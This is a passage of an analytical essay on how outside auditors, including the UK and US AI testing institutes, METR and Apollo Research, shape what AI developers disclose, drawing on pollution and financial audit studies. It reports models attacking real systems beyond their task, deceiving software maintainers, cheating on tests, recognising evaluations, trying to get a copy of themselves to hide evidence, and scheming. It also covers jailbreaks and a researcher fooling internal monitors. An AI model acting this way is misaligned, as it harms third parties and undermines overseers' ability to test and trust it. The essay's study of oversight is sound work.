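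Shroff observed how much money the companies raised and invested, and inferred that their accounts had become better or easier to believe. The companies were responding to a favourable inspection report, so this is not a presence effect, but it does suggest a commercial reason for a developer to want a credible auditor. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, similarly find that investors react more strongly to earnings news once the PCAOB's oversight begins.

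However, a clean report can mislead if the inspector has become lenient. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog commentary, there is reason to suspect that the PCAOB is under pressure to overlook faults at the largest audit firms. Duflo and colleagues had a similar worry that the engineers doing the backchecks in Gujarat might begin to collude with the auditors over time.

*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* reports a survey of 170 inspectors in 20 countries on why auditors respond to inspections. The most widely accepted reason was publicity, with 80% agreeing that auditors did not want criticism in an inspection report, while 74% cited the risk of enforcement and fines. Yet in most countries the law forbids inspectors to publish what they find about individual audit firms.

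About 86% of the inspectors said auditors frequently increased their documentation after an inspection, and 64% said auditors frequently did more testing. Inspectors have a reason to rate inspections favorably. The survey partly addresses this concern by showing that an accounting measure of audit quality improved more in countries where inspectors reported such changes.

### Checks that come on a known day

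An auditor who can check only some of the time will have less influence if the company knows when. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to find that air quality in the monitored areas was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off.

The satellites measured only air quality, so Zou had to infer why it changed. Weekly patterns in traffic and factory work are an unlikely cause, because the six-day monitoring schedule falls on each day of the week in turn. The improvement on monitored days was greatest in periods of high pollution, when an area was most likely to break federal rules. Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The monitors changed behaviour mostly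 while they were running, so their readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was.

The Gujarat audits had a similar weakness. Plants under both sets of terms knew in advance when auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. The unannounced backchecks could reveal this, and they also showed whether the auditor had reported honestly.

Financial auditors also sometimes prepare for inspections. In the inspectors' survey, only 8% said auditors never "fix" closed files before an inspection, though 48% said this was rare. A third said auditors never improperly obtain confidential information about upcoming inspections, and 48% said this was rare. Inspections improved audit quality less in countries where inspectors thought such leaks occurred.

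An AI developer usually knows which week an auditor will test its model and which version the auditor will receive. It could apply its strictest safeguards to that version, or delay a risky change until the auditor had finished. The model may also detect a test and behave differently without any decision by the developer, a problem that has no counterpart in air pollution.

Surprise checks are easier for AI in one respect, because once a model is on sale, an auditor can open an ordinary customer account and repeat the audit's tests without telling the developer. This would show whether the public version still behaved like the audited one. The auditor could not check unreleased models or the developer's internal test results this way, and there is no equivalent of Zou's satellite data to track them between audits.

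### Which conditions AI auditing shares

The incentives in these studies are familiar from AI, but the institutions around them are much stronger.

| Condition | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Financial audits under the PCAOB | AI safety audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard measures | Legal limits, and the same pollutants measured in the same way | Accounting rules and standard forms of opinion | Few agreed measures, and tests that change from model to model |
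| Penalties | Fines, closure, loss of power and water | Enforcement against auditors and public criticism | Mostly damage to reputation, with some newer legal duties |
| Similar organisations | 473 plants, mostly in textiles | Many listed companies and audit firms | A small number of leading developers |
| Checks on the auditor | Random, unannounced repeat measurements | Regular inspections of audit files | Occasional overlap between auditors, each using its own tests |

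AI auditing lacks standard measures, which is the hardest problem for anyone who wants to copy the backchecks. If two engineers measure the same chimney with the same equipment and get very different results, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. But two honest auditors of the same AI model can get different results because one wrote better prompts, gave the model more tools or spent another week testing. A second team would have to rerun the first team's tests from the first team's records, with the same settings, before a difference in results could be much evidence of dishonesty.

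AI audits can also be easier to backcheck than pollution audits. A factory's pollution varies from day to day, so a backcheck ten days later measures different emissions. With AI, a second team can repeat the auditor's test months later on the exact same version of the model, but only if the developer has kept that version and lets the team use it. The model's answers will still vary by chance, but repeated runs can show by how much.

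Accurate audits achieve less when penalties are weak. In the year before the Gujarat trial, the regulator disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Even so, more truthful reports had little visible effect on plants moderately over the limit, which had less to fear from the regulator. An accurate audit alone may likewise give an AI developer with a moderately bad test result little reason to change.

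The small number of AI developers makes it hard to repeat any of these studies for AI. Duflo and colleagues judged that even 473 plants were too few to test each part of their reform separately. Researchers could instead randomise within a developer, for example by randomly selecting which risk areas in each system card a second auditor would recheck. Over many releases, they could compare what the developer wrote about the selected areas with what it wrote about the others. The developer would have to know the selection before writing the card, or it would have no reason to treat the areas differently. The staff writing the card might also become more careful about every area, which would hide some of the effect.

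In Gujarat, the same audit firm reported differently under different terms. This is the finding most likely to carry over to AI auditing, because it depended on the auditors' incentives and not on anything specific to smoke or wastewater. Many AI auditors depend on developers for access even when they take no fee, and an auditor that publishes an embarrassing result may worry that it won't be invited to test the next model. A flat fee from a central fund would not remove that worry if the developer could still choose whom to invite.

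## Government testers in the UK and the US

The UK and US governments fund AISI and CAISI, respectively, so neither institute needs a fee from the companies whose models it tests. But each developer decides whether to give them access to an unreleased model, for how long, and with which safeguards removed.

### From promises to agreements

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that internal and outside experts would test their models before release. That November, at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers backed a plan for governments to help test new models. The British government and the press described this as a promise of access before release, but the summit's statement on testing contained no specific commitments.

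By early 2024, Google DeepMind was the only developer publicly known to have recently given AISI an unreleased model, and that access was minimal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

Anthropic gave AISI the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, but debate then shifted to how much access AISI had. In a post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critic inferred that AISI had only the shallowest access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Unraveling relies on the same inference from silence, but the inference is weaker here because Anthropic might have kept the terms private whatever they were.

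The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK's AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

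### What the institutes can see and publish

By May 2026 CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI model versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. AISI can also have a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, switched off.

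Testing time is more limited. The two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 during what they called a "limited period of pre-deployment access", and AISI's sabotage tests of Opus 4.5 took eight days. Access to a model's internals is even more limited. For example, AISI's published findings on GPT-6 Astra are based on the model's actions and chain of thought, with no sign that AISI could examine or alter its activations.

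It is less clear whether the institutes have a right to publish their results. NIST says CAISI's agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and keep the government informed, but it doesn't mention publishing results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with private assessors. Those assessors need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and anything they learn from an unreleased model counts as confidential. But OpenAI lists its work with CAISI and AISI separately, so the institutes may have different terms.

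### Comparing the institutes' reports with the developers'

For each of four models that the institutes tested before release, the developer published first.

| Model | Developer's launch documents | Institute's report | What the developer disclosed at launch about the government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | The institutes' names, without results |
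| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | The institutes' names, and a note that their results were not included |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | AISI's main results and some of its caveats, but no result from CAISI's biology test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | AISI's main results and caveats |

The developer may publish first because of a contractual restriction, or only because of courtesy and the time it takes to write a report. Either way, customers and journalists have only the developer's account when they are paying most attention.

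The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model the institutes tested jointly. They covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, though MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that they ran "separate but complementary tests". Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) even includes the instructions for the US institute's automated grader. The US institute found that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, defeated most of the safeguards it tried. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that both the biology and the safeguard results showed significant shortcomings.

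For four weeks, Anthropic's customers knew that two governments had tested the model but not that one had defeated most of the safeguards it tested. The institutes also withheld some results, publishing only the US findings for biology, according to MLex.

OpenAI did much the same with o1. It announced that the institutes had tested a version of the model, but it left their results out of the system card. The institutes published their results 13 days later.

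Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's card for Astra both include AISI's results. This looks like progress since the 2024 launches, and it may have happened partly because the developers expected AISI to publish soon. But the developers may have had little to include in 2024 because the institutes had not finished their analysis in time.

Some of what the institutes publish would be difficult for a developer to produce. In April 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several rivals on the same hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on the expert-level tasks 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 48.6% for its Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI probably couldn't have made that comparison itself, because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale.

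AISI can also test a model again after its launch. In April, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts in May and also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. A system card written for the April launch could not have included either of the May results.

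### AISI's tests on the live internet

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It wanted to compare two simulated networks and see what the models could do at their best, so it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models access to the live internet. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of declaring an incident and published its findings a week later in its *Incident Report*.

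The models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived its maintainers, one of whom refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though a few actions had limited effects.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
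| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts suggest a rate of about 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs weren't independent. Some models found and used material that earlier ones had left online, and a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. AISI was also unsure when the models understood that they were acting in the real world.

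AISI reported its own mistakes in the same document. It had set up the task wrongly in some runs, so that going beyond the intended limits looked to the model like the only way to succeed. It hadn't told the models how they could use the internet, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. AISI said these errors didn't fully explain the behaviour, because some models did the same when the task was set up correctly. It planned an independent review by METR and, in October, published further posts on its security and Mythos 5's behaviour.

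The developers couldn't have included this incident in the models' launch documents because it happened later. But OpenAI published its own account, confirming the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and repeating AISI's point about the missing instructions. OpenAI would have had no reason to write this account without AISI's tests. The account is weaker evidence that OpenAI became more open in general, since both companies had already begun to disclose similar incidents from their own testing.

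AISI also had unusual control over what became public, because it had the full records of the runs and had to warn GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and other affected parties. Unlike with an ordinary test inside a sealed system, outsiders knew about this incident, so a developer would have struggled to keep it quiet even if it had wanted to.

### What OpenAI and AISI reported about GPT-6 Astra

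AISI used the incident to design a new test and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before release. The model attempted difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything it could reach, so it couldn't affect a real system.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on AISI's results. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI told it more explicitly not to use the internet, that fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. AISI's older sabotage tests were more reassuring, as Astra never sabotaged safety research in them and very rarely refused to help with it.

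The same card describes OpenAI's own test of a similar danger. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks, with decoy targets nearby that the models weren't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, and Astra made none. Without AISI's test, readers of the card would have seen Astra's score of zero on this question but not the 12%.

That makes Astra the clearest candidate for a presence effect among these cases, although OpenAI might have built a broader test of its own after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI warns that the zero is limited evidence about other tasks. It added to its discussion of such limits on 9 September, six days after the card first appeared.

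AISI's results had less influence on how OpenAI summarised the model. The card opens with seven points that OpenAI considers most important about the launch's safety, and none of them mentions AISI's finding. One is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developer intends. The section on AISI's tests gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't tell whether Astra did better or worse than its predecessor on AISI's test.

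AISI answered that question 25 days after the launch. According to AISI's summary, its new evaluation found that Astra carried out this kind of attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web, reporting on the post, gave the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card gave a figure of 12%, but the 29.2% may come from different runs or a different way of counting, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI understated anything.

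The two accounts can also both be true. OpenAI based its claim about alignment on many tests, including a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, while AISI tested a narrow range of behaviour. Astra also often considered whether it was in a simulation, and AISI didn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions. But AISI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol was a serious exception to OpenAI's headline claim, and readers learned of it only after the launch. By 29 September OpenAI had logged six changes to the card, but described none of them as a change to the summary of AISI's findings.

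### When a developer doesn't invite the institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. Comparable American organisations did get access.

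The decision came four weeks after AISI had attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. It may have been retaliation, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests while it tightened its controls, and in June the US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5. Neither fully explains the decision, because the pause evidently didn't keep American testers out, and Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even while Anthropic restricted it to selected US organisations. Anthropic has not explained its decision publicly. OpenAI, whose model was also involved in the incident, gave AISI access to Astra.

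Mythos 5.1 is a rare major release that AISI did not test before launch, and Anthropic still disclosed unfavourable results about it. In Anthropic's own simulations, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to Ticong. Anthropic cautioned that these figures don't predict real-world behaviour. AISI may still have influenced the disclosure, because its August report had already drawn attention to the problem, and Anthropic was still reviewing the transcripts of AISI's tests.

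Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", as TNW reported. He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. In early April a Google product director told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. By the time of that statement, Google had opened the model to users of its free service.

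Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April it added a longer account of its tests for dangerous capabilities. The account mentioned outside testers but did not name them or reveal whether AISI was among them.

Google had disclosed more about testers' access a year earlier. In its report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, it said that outside groups had black-box access to a February 2024 version for several weeks, could turn its safety filters down or off, designed their own tests and were paid. It didn't name those groups either, but readers could at least judge how thorough the testing might have been.

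In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Companies there had agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments helped assess their models' risks. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had tested the model, along with other testers that it now named. But it had given AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

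AISI's involvement therefore came too late to influence the launch, and for months it had no visible effect on what Google disclosed. The facts emerged after politicians and a journalist asked about them directly. The posts AISI had published by late October 2026 include reports on particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none devoted to a Gemini model, so Google could leave AISI out of its model card with little risk that an AISI report would draw attention to the omission.

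### Fixes before release

Government testing can also lead a developer to change a model without adding much to its card. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

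OpenAI described similar work in September 2025. AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and some of those reports led to fixes. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent after its release, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Both companies chose to publicise these fixes, which made them look responsive, and outsiders can't tell how many findings led to no change. But the fixes show that an auditor's main effect may be on safety rather than disclosure. A developer that repairs a weakness before launch has less to disclose, so a very productive audit could be followed by a short system card.

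This kind of testing may only work if testers report their findings to the developer privately. A tester who published a new jailbreak immediately would help attackers, and the developer might then refuse to share its next set of filters. But private reporting also lets the developer decide whether the public ever learns about the weaknesses it didn't fix.

### More disclosure or borrowed credibility?

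Government testing may reveal facts that developers would otherwise withhold. It may also make a developer's account more believable, even though the developer still decides what it includes.

The 2024 launches fit the second description better. Anthropic and OpenAI could both announce that two governments had tested their models, and for weeks readers had no results to check the announcements against. Naming the institutes offered some reassurance regardless of what the tests had found. Readers might reasonably have assumed that a government would object if it had found a serious problem, though neither institute had the power to stop a release.

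The Astra case fits the first description better. OpenAI reported both the clean sabotage result and the 60 runs in which Astra attacked outside targets. If it had wanted only to benefit from AISI's reputation, it could have left out the attacks. But OpenAI probably expected AISI to publish, so leaving them out would have delayed the news by a few weeks at most and then made OpenAI look dishonest. In the earlier arithmetic, *p* was one because AISI had already found the problem, and *q* was high.

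In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic included results from AISI, which published its own report two days later, but not from CAISI's biology test. This is consistent with developers disclosing more when they expect the tester to publish. But the tests also covered different subjects, and even the institutes published less about biology than about other subjects in their first joint test. A fairer comparison would need both institutes to test the same risk, with only one of them free to publish.

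Publishing a result seems to do more to get it into the developer's card than to make it prominent there. OpenAI reported AISI's worst finding about Astra in section 8.8 but left it out of the opening summary, which many more people will read. AISI could reduce the advantage this gives the developer by publishing on launch day, but it would need enough time with the model beforehand and the developer's agreement.

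The institutes don't need a developer to grant them access to models that anyone can download. In July 2026 they jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Moonshot could retaliate by withholding its next model only if it stopped releasing models openly.

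## Outside reviews of risk reports and unreleased models

AISI and CAISI learn about unreleased models mainly by testing them. But some important facts about a model are hard to get from tests, such as whether it learned in training to hide its reasoning. METR, the non-profit that obtained OpenAI's attestation about GPT-5, also questions developers in writing and reviews drafts of their risk reports. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, has concentrated on the models themselves and now argues that it needs access to their internals. Both groups depend on developers for access. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

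### What METR asked OpenAI about GPT-5

METR spent three weeks before GPT-5's release in August 2025 evaluating whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, sabotage that research, mislead researchers about its own abilities, or copy itself and run outside anyone's control. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5 system card that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for its predecessor, o3. METR also used another AI model to review the reasoning from 789 test runs. The review found no clear evidence that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose, though METR staff who read some of the reasoning saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach.

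These results would mean much less if OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR couldn't see the training, so it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. The first two columns below follow OpenAI's summary in the card, and the third gives the reason each answer mattered.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated | If the statement were false |
|---|---|---|
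| Training had not made METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Clean reasoning would say little about the model's intentions |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or sabotaging research | Its abilities fitted the growth in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume | Experience with earlier models would be a poor guide |
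| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers had seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results, and of no technique or tool that drastically improved performance | METR might have measured a weaker model than the one OpenAI's staff used |

METR tentatively concluded that all the dangers it had looked for were unlikely, and would probably remain so for a slightly more capable successor. It based its conclusions about speeding up research and escaping control largely on how far the model's measured abilities fell short of what these would require. Its conclusion about deception depended more on OpenAI's answers. METR hadn't taken rigorous measures against deliberate underperformance, so it accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have faked the results. After reviewing what OpenAI had told it, METR thought such a jump in ability was unlikely. METR's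 *Progress Report* (2025) confirms that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

Three weeks of testing could not show whether the answers were true. Given their wording, OpenAI could also have answered honestly even if it held evidence that cast doubt on a result, as long as it knew of none that "directly" contradicted it. Readers can't examine the wording closely because METR cut the checklist's specific language, among other things, from its public report, according to Lucas Sato, a METR staff member. He added that none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions.

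Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI discusses its general policy of keeping reasoning monitorable, but it would have had little reason to include these particular assurances if METR hadn't asked for them. In the card, METR also criticizes the whole arrangement. The risks it studied arise partly from internal use and theft of the model, so if METR had found a serious danger, the best time to act would have passed by the time it received access.

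### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In an October 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR, and called the exercise practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy (Anthropic, 2025).

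Both models were already on sale when METR officially started its review on 20 August, so the review could not delay their launch. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team read the full draft and a copy showing the cuts Anthropic planned for the public version. The team also saw a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

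METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions similar to those in the GPT-5 checklist, and published the questions but not the answers. It also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, which gave them a chance to notice a false one. METR then arranged to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers and compare what they said. It completed only one interview before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

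Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. A model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report, and later explained in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models.

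This is one of the clearest presence effects in AI auditing so far. METR could not have found the mistake through its access to the models, and it never saw the training process, but it asked a question specific enough that Anthropic had to check its own work. The formal models of withholding don't cover this case, because the developers in them always know what evidence they have. Anthropic apparently didn't, so the public could get a false picture without anyone intending to hide anything. The account is METR's, but Anthropic reviewed it before publication and made no changes.

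METR assessed how much Anthropic's redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small and mostly concerned training methods and differences between models. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers knew that nothing else had been silently removed.

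METR accepted the cuts but asked Anthropic to summarise one group of them, which covered evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. The final report says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence METR relied on but not the estimate itself, which METR couldn't directly verify.

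METR agreed with the report's conclusion but thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 couldn't hide its intentions. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't do so reliably on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or leaving a bad motive out of written reasoning, might be simple enough for the model to do by something like instinct. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with the report, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The drop is only a rough measure of METR's influence, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic could settle others by softening a claim without adding evidence.

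### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

METR's next review came closer to showing how an auditor changes a developer's report. Anthropic sent METR the unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, answered more than two dozen questions, and received a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR published separate reviews of the two versions and recommends the first because it covers the report METR originally received (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to update the public report in line with the March version.

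Comparing the two reviews partly shows *D*₁ − *D*₀, the difference an auditor makes to disclosure. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, lists two significant and six minor issues that METR dropped after Anthropic revised the report. One significant issue was that the report had focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, when they might also arise earlier. The other was that the report had been unclear about which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

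Anthropic also disclosed more about a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. In the first version, Anthropic said only that it had not gotten the model to perform at its best and didn't trust the results. METR asked how well the model had performed. Anthropic told METR privately that performance was low, then added enough detail to the report to settle the issue.

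The comparison probably understates METR's influence. Anthropic knew that METR would read the February version and may have written it more carefully for that reason. That part of the presence effect would already have been in the report before METR commented.

Some facts reached the public only through METR's review. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic human check suggested that those environments were no worse than the rest. Anthropic also told METR that its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR was somewhat reassured that the model was probably less capable, but the problems made it slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

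METR still disagreed with parts of the revised report. It marked itself "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognise many of the tests' artificial scenarios, and noted bad behaviour that the tests had missed.

METR also objected to how Anthropic presented a staff survey, one of its main pieces of evidence that the model's abilities were limited. The report said none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. According to the system card, five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after a follow-up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Both documents were public, but a reader would have had to compare them to see the problem.

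The redactions raised fewer objections. METR found all five reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could release part of one with little downside and should have given "operational security" as a further reason for another. METR did not judge whether the report should have included each fact that Anthropic had shared only in private correspondence. Readers can see where text was redacted, but they learn about these private facts only when METR mentions them.

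Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This resembles the earlier example of an auditor who can reveal only that a result exists. The disclosure made the veto harder to use, because METR's silence would have looked suspicious if Anthropic had blocked the review. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about Anthropic's training.

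METR used the two-version format again in May to review the section of another Anthropic report that covers the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again criticises Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing METR's own research on how unreliable such answers are. It also says the report overlooks the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before automating it completely. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November.

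### METR's pilot inside four companies

A reviewer who starts from a developer's report may miss risks that the developer left out. From February to March 2026, METR instead gathered its own evidence about AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored the models.

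METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that they could not have made it very hard to shut down. The assessment covered models in internal use, whether or not their developers planned to release them. This partly addressed METR's complaint about the timing of the GPT-5 evaluation.

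METR still had to take some of the evidence on trust. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it relied partly on the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. It also used incidents that companies had reported privately. But in a separate project that an Anthropic employee proposed, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought.

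A developer might otherwise keep a finding like the one about the monitors to itself. METR could test this one directly, but Anthropic still had to agree to its publication. For the main assessment, METR wrote each company a private report. The company then decided which non-public facts METR could use, but it had no right to approve the final public report.

METR made substantial concessions to do this work. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed, but can't rule out that a fifth began and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR says it made such choices partly to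 protect its relationships with the companies, though it stands by its conclusions.

The next month OpenAI again had the right to approve what METR wrote. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without safeguards, and OpenAI updated its answers to the main questions from the pilot. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

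| METR's work | What developers could control | Effect on what METR published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Review before publication | No changes |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Redactions and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Four-company pilot, May 2026 | Use of their own non-public information, and a silent exit | METR removed some supporting details |
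| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approval of METR's post | No change to conclusions or tone |

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation also shows that an auditor can come to depend on the developer's information when its own test fails. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours, but counting cheating as success raised that figure to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure reliable. It based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research mainly on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

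OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because its monitoring might catch worse behaviour too. This looks less reassuring in hindsight, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two weeks later. METR had also warned that future models might show fewer problems only because they had learned to evade detection, and that ordinary pre-release tests could not distinguish this from real improvement.

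### Apollo Research and models that recognise a test

Apollo's work has led developers to publish some awkward results. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic reported the advice in the model's system card and said it had since largely fixed the underlying problem.

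The disclosure was candid, but Anthropic risked less by making it than it appears, because it could present the finding as a fault in a version that customers would never use. Disclosing the same advice about the final model would have tested its openness much more. Apollo's findings also reached another auditor, METR, which Anthropic later allowed to discuss them with Apollo during the sabotage review.

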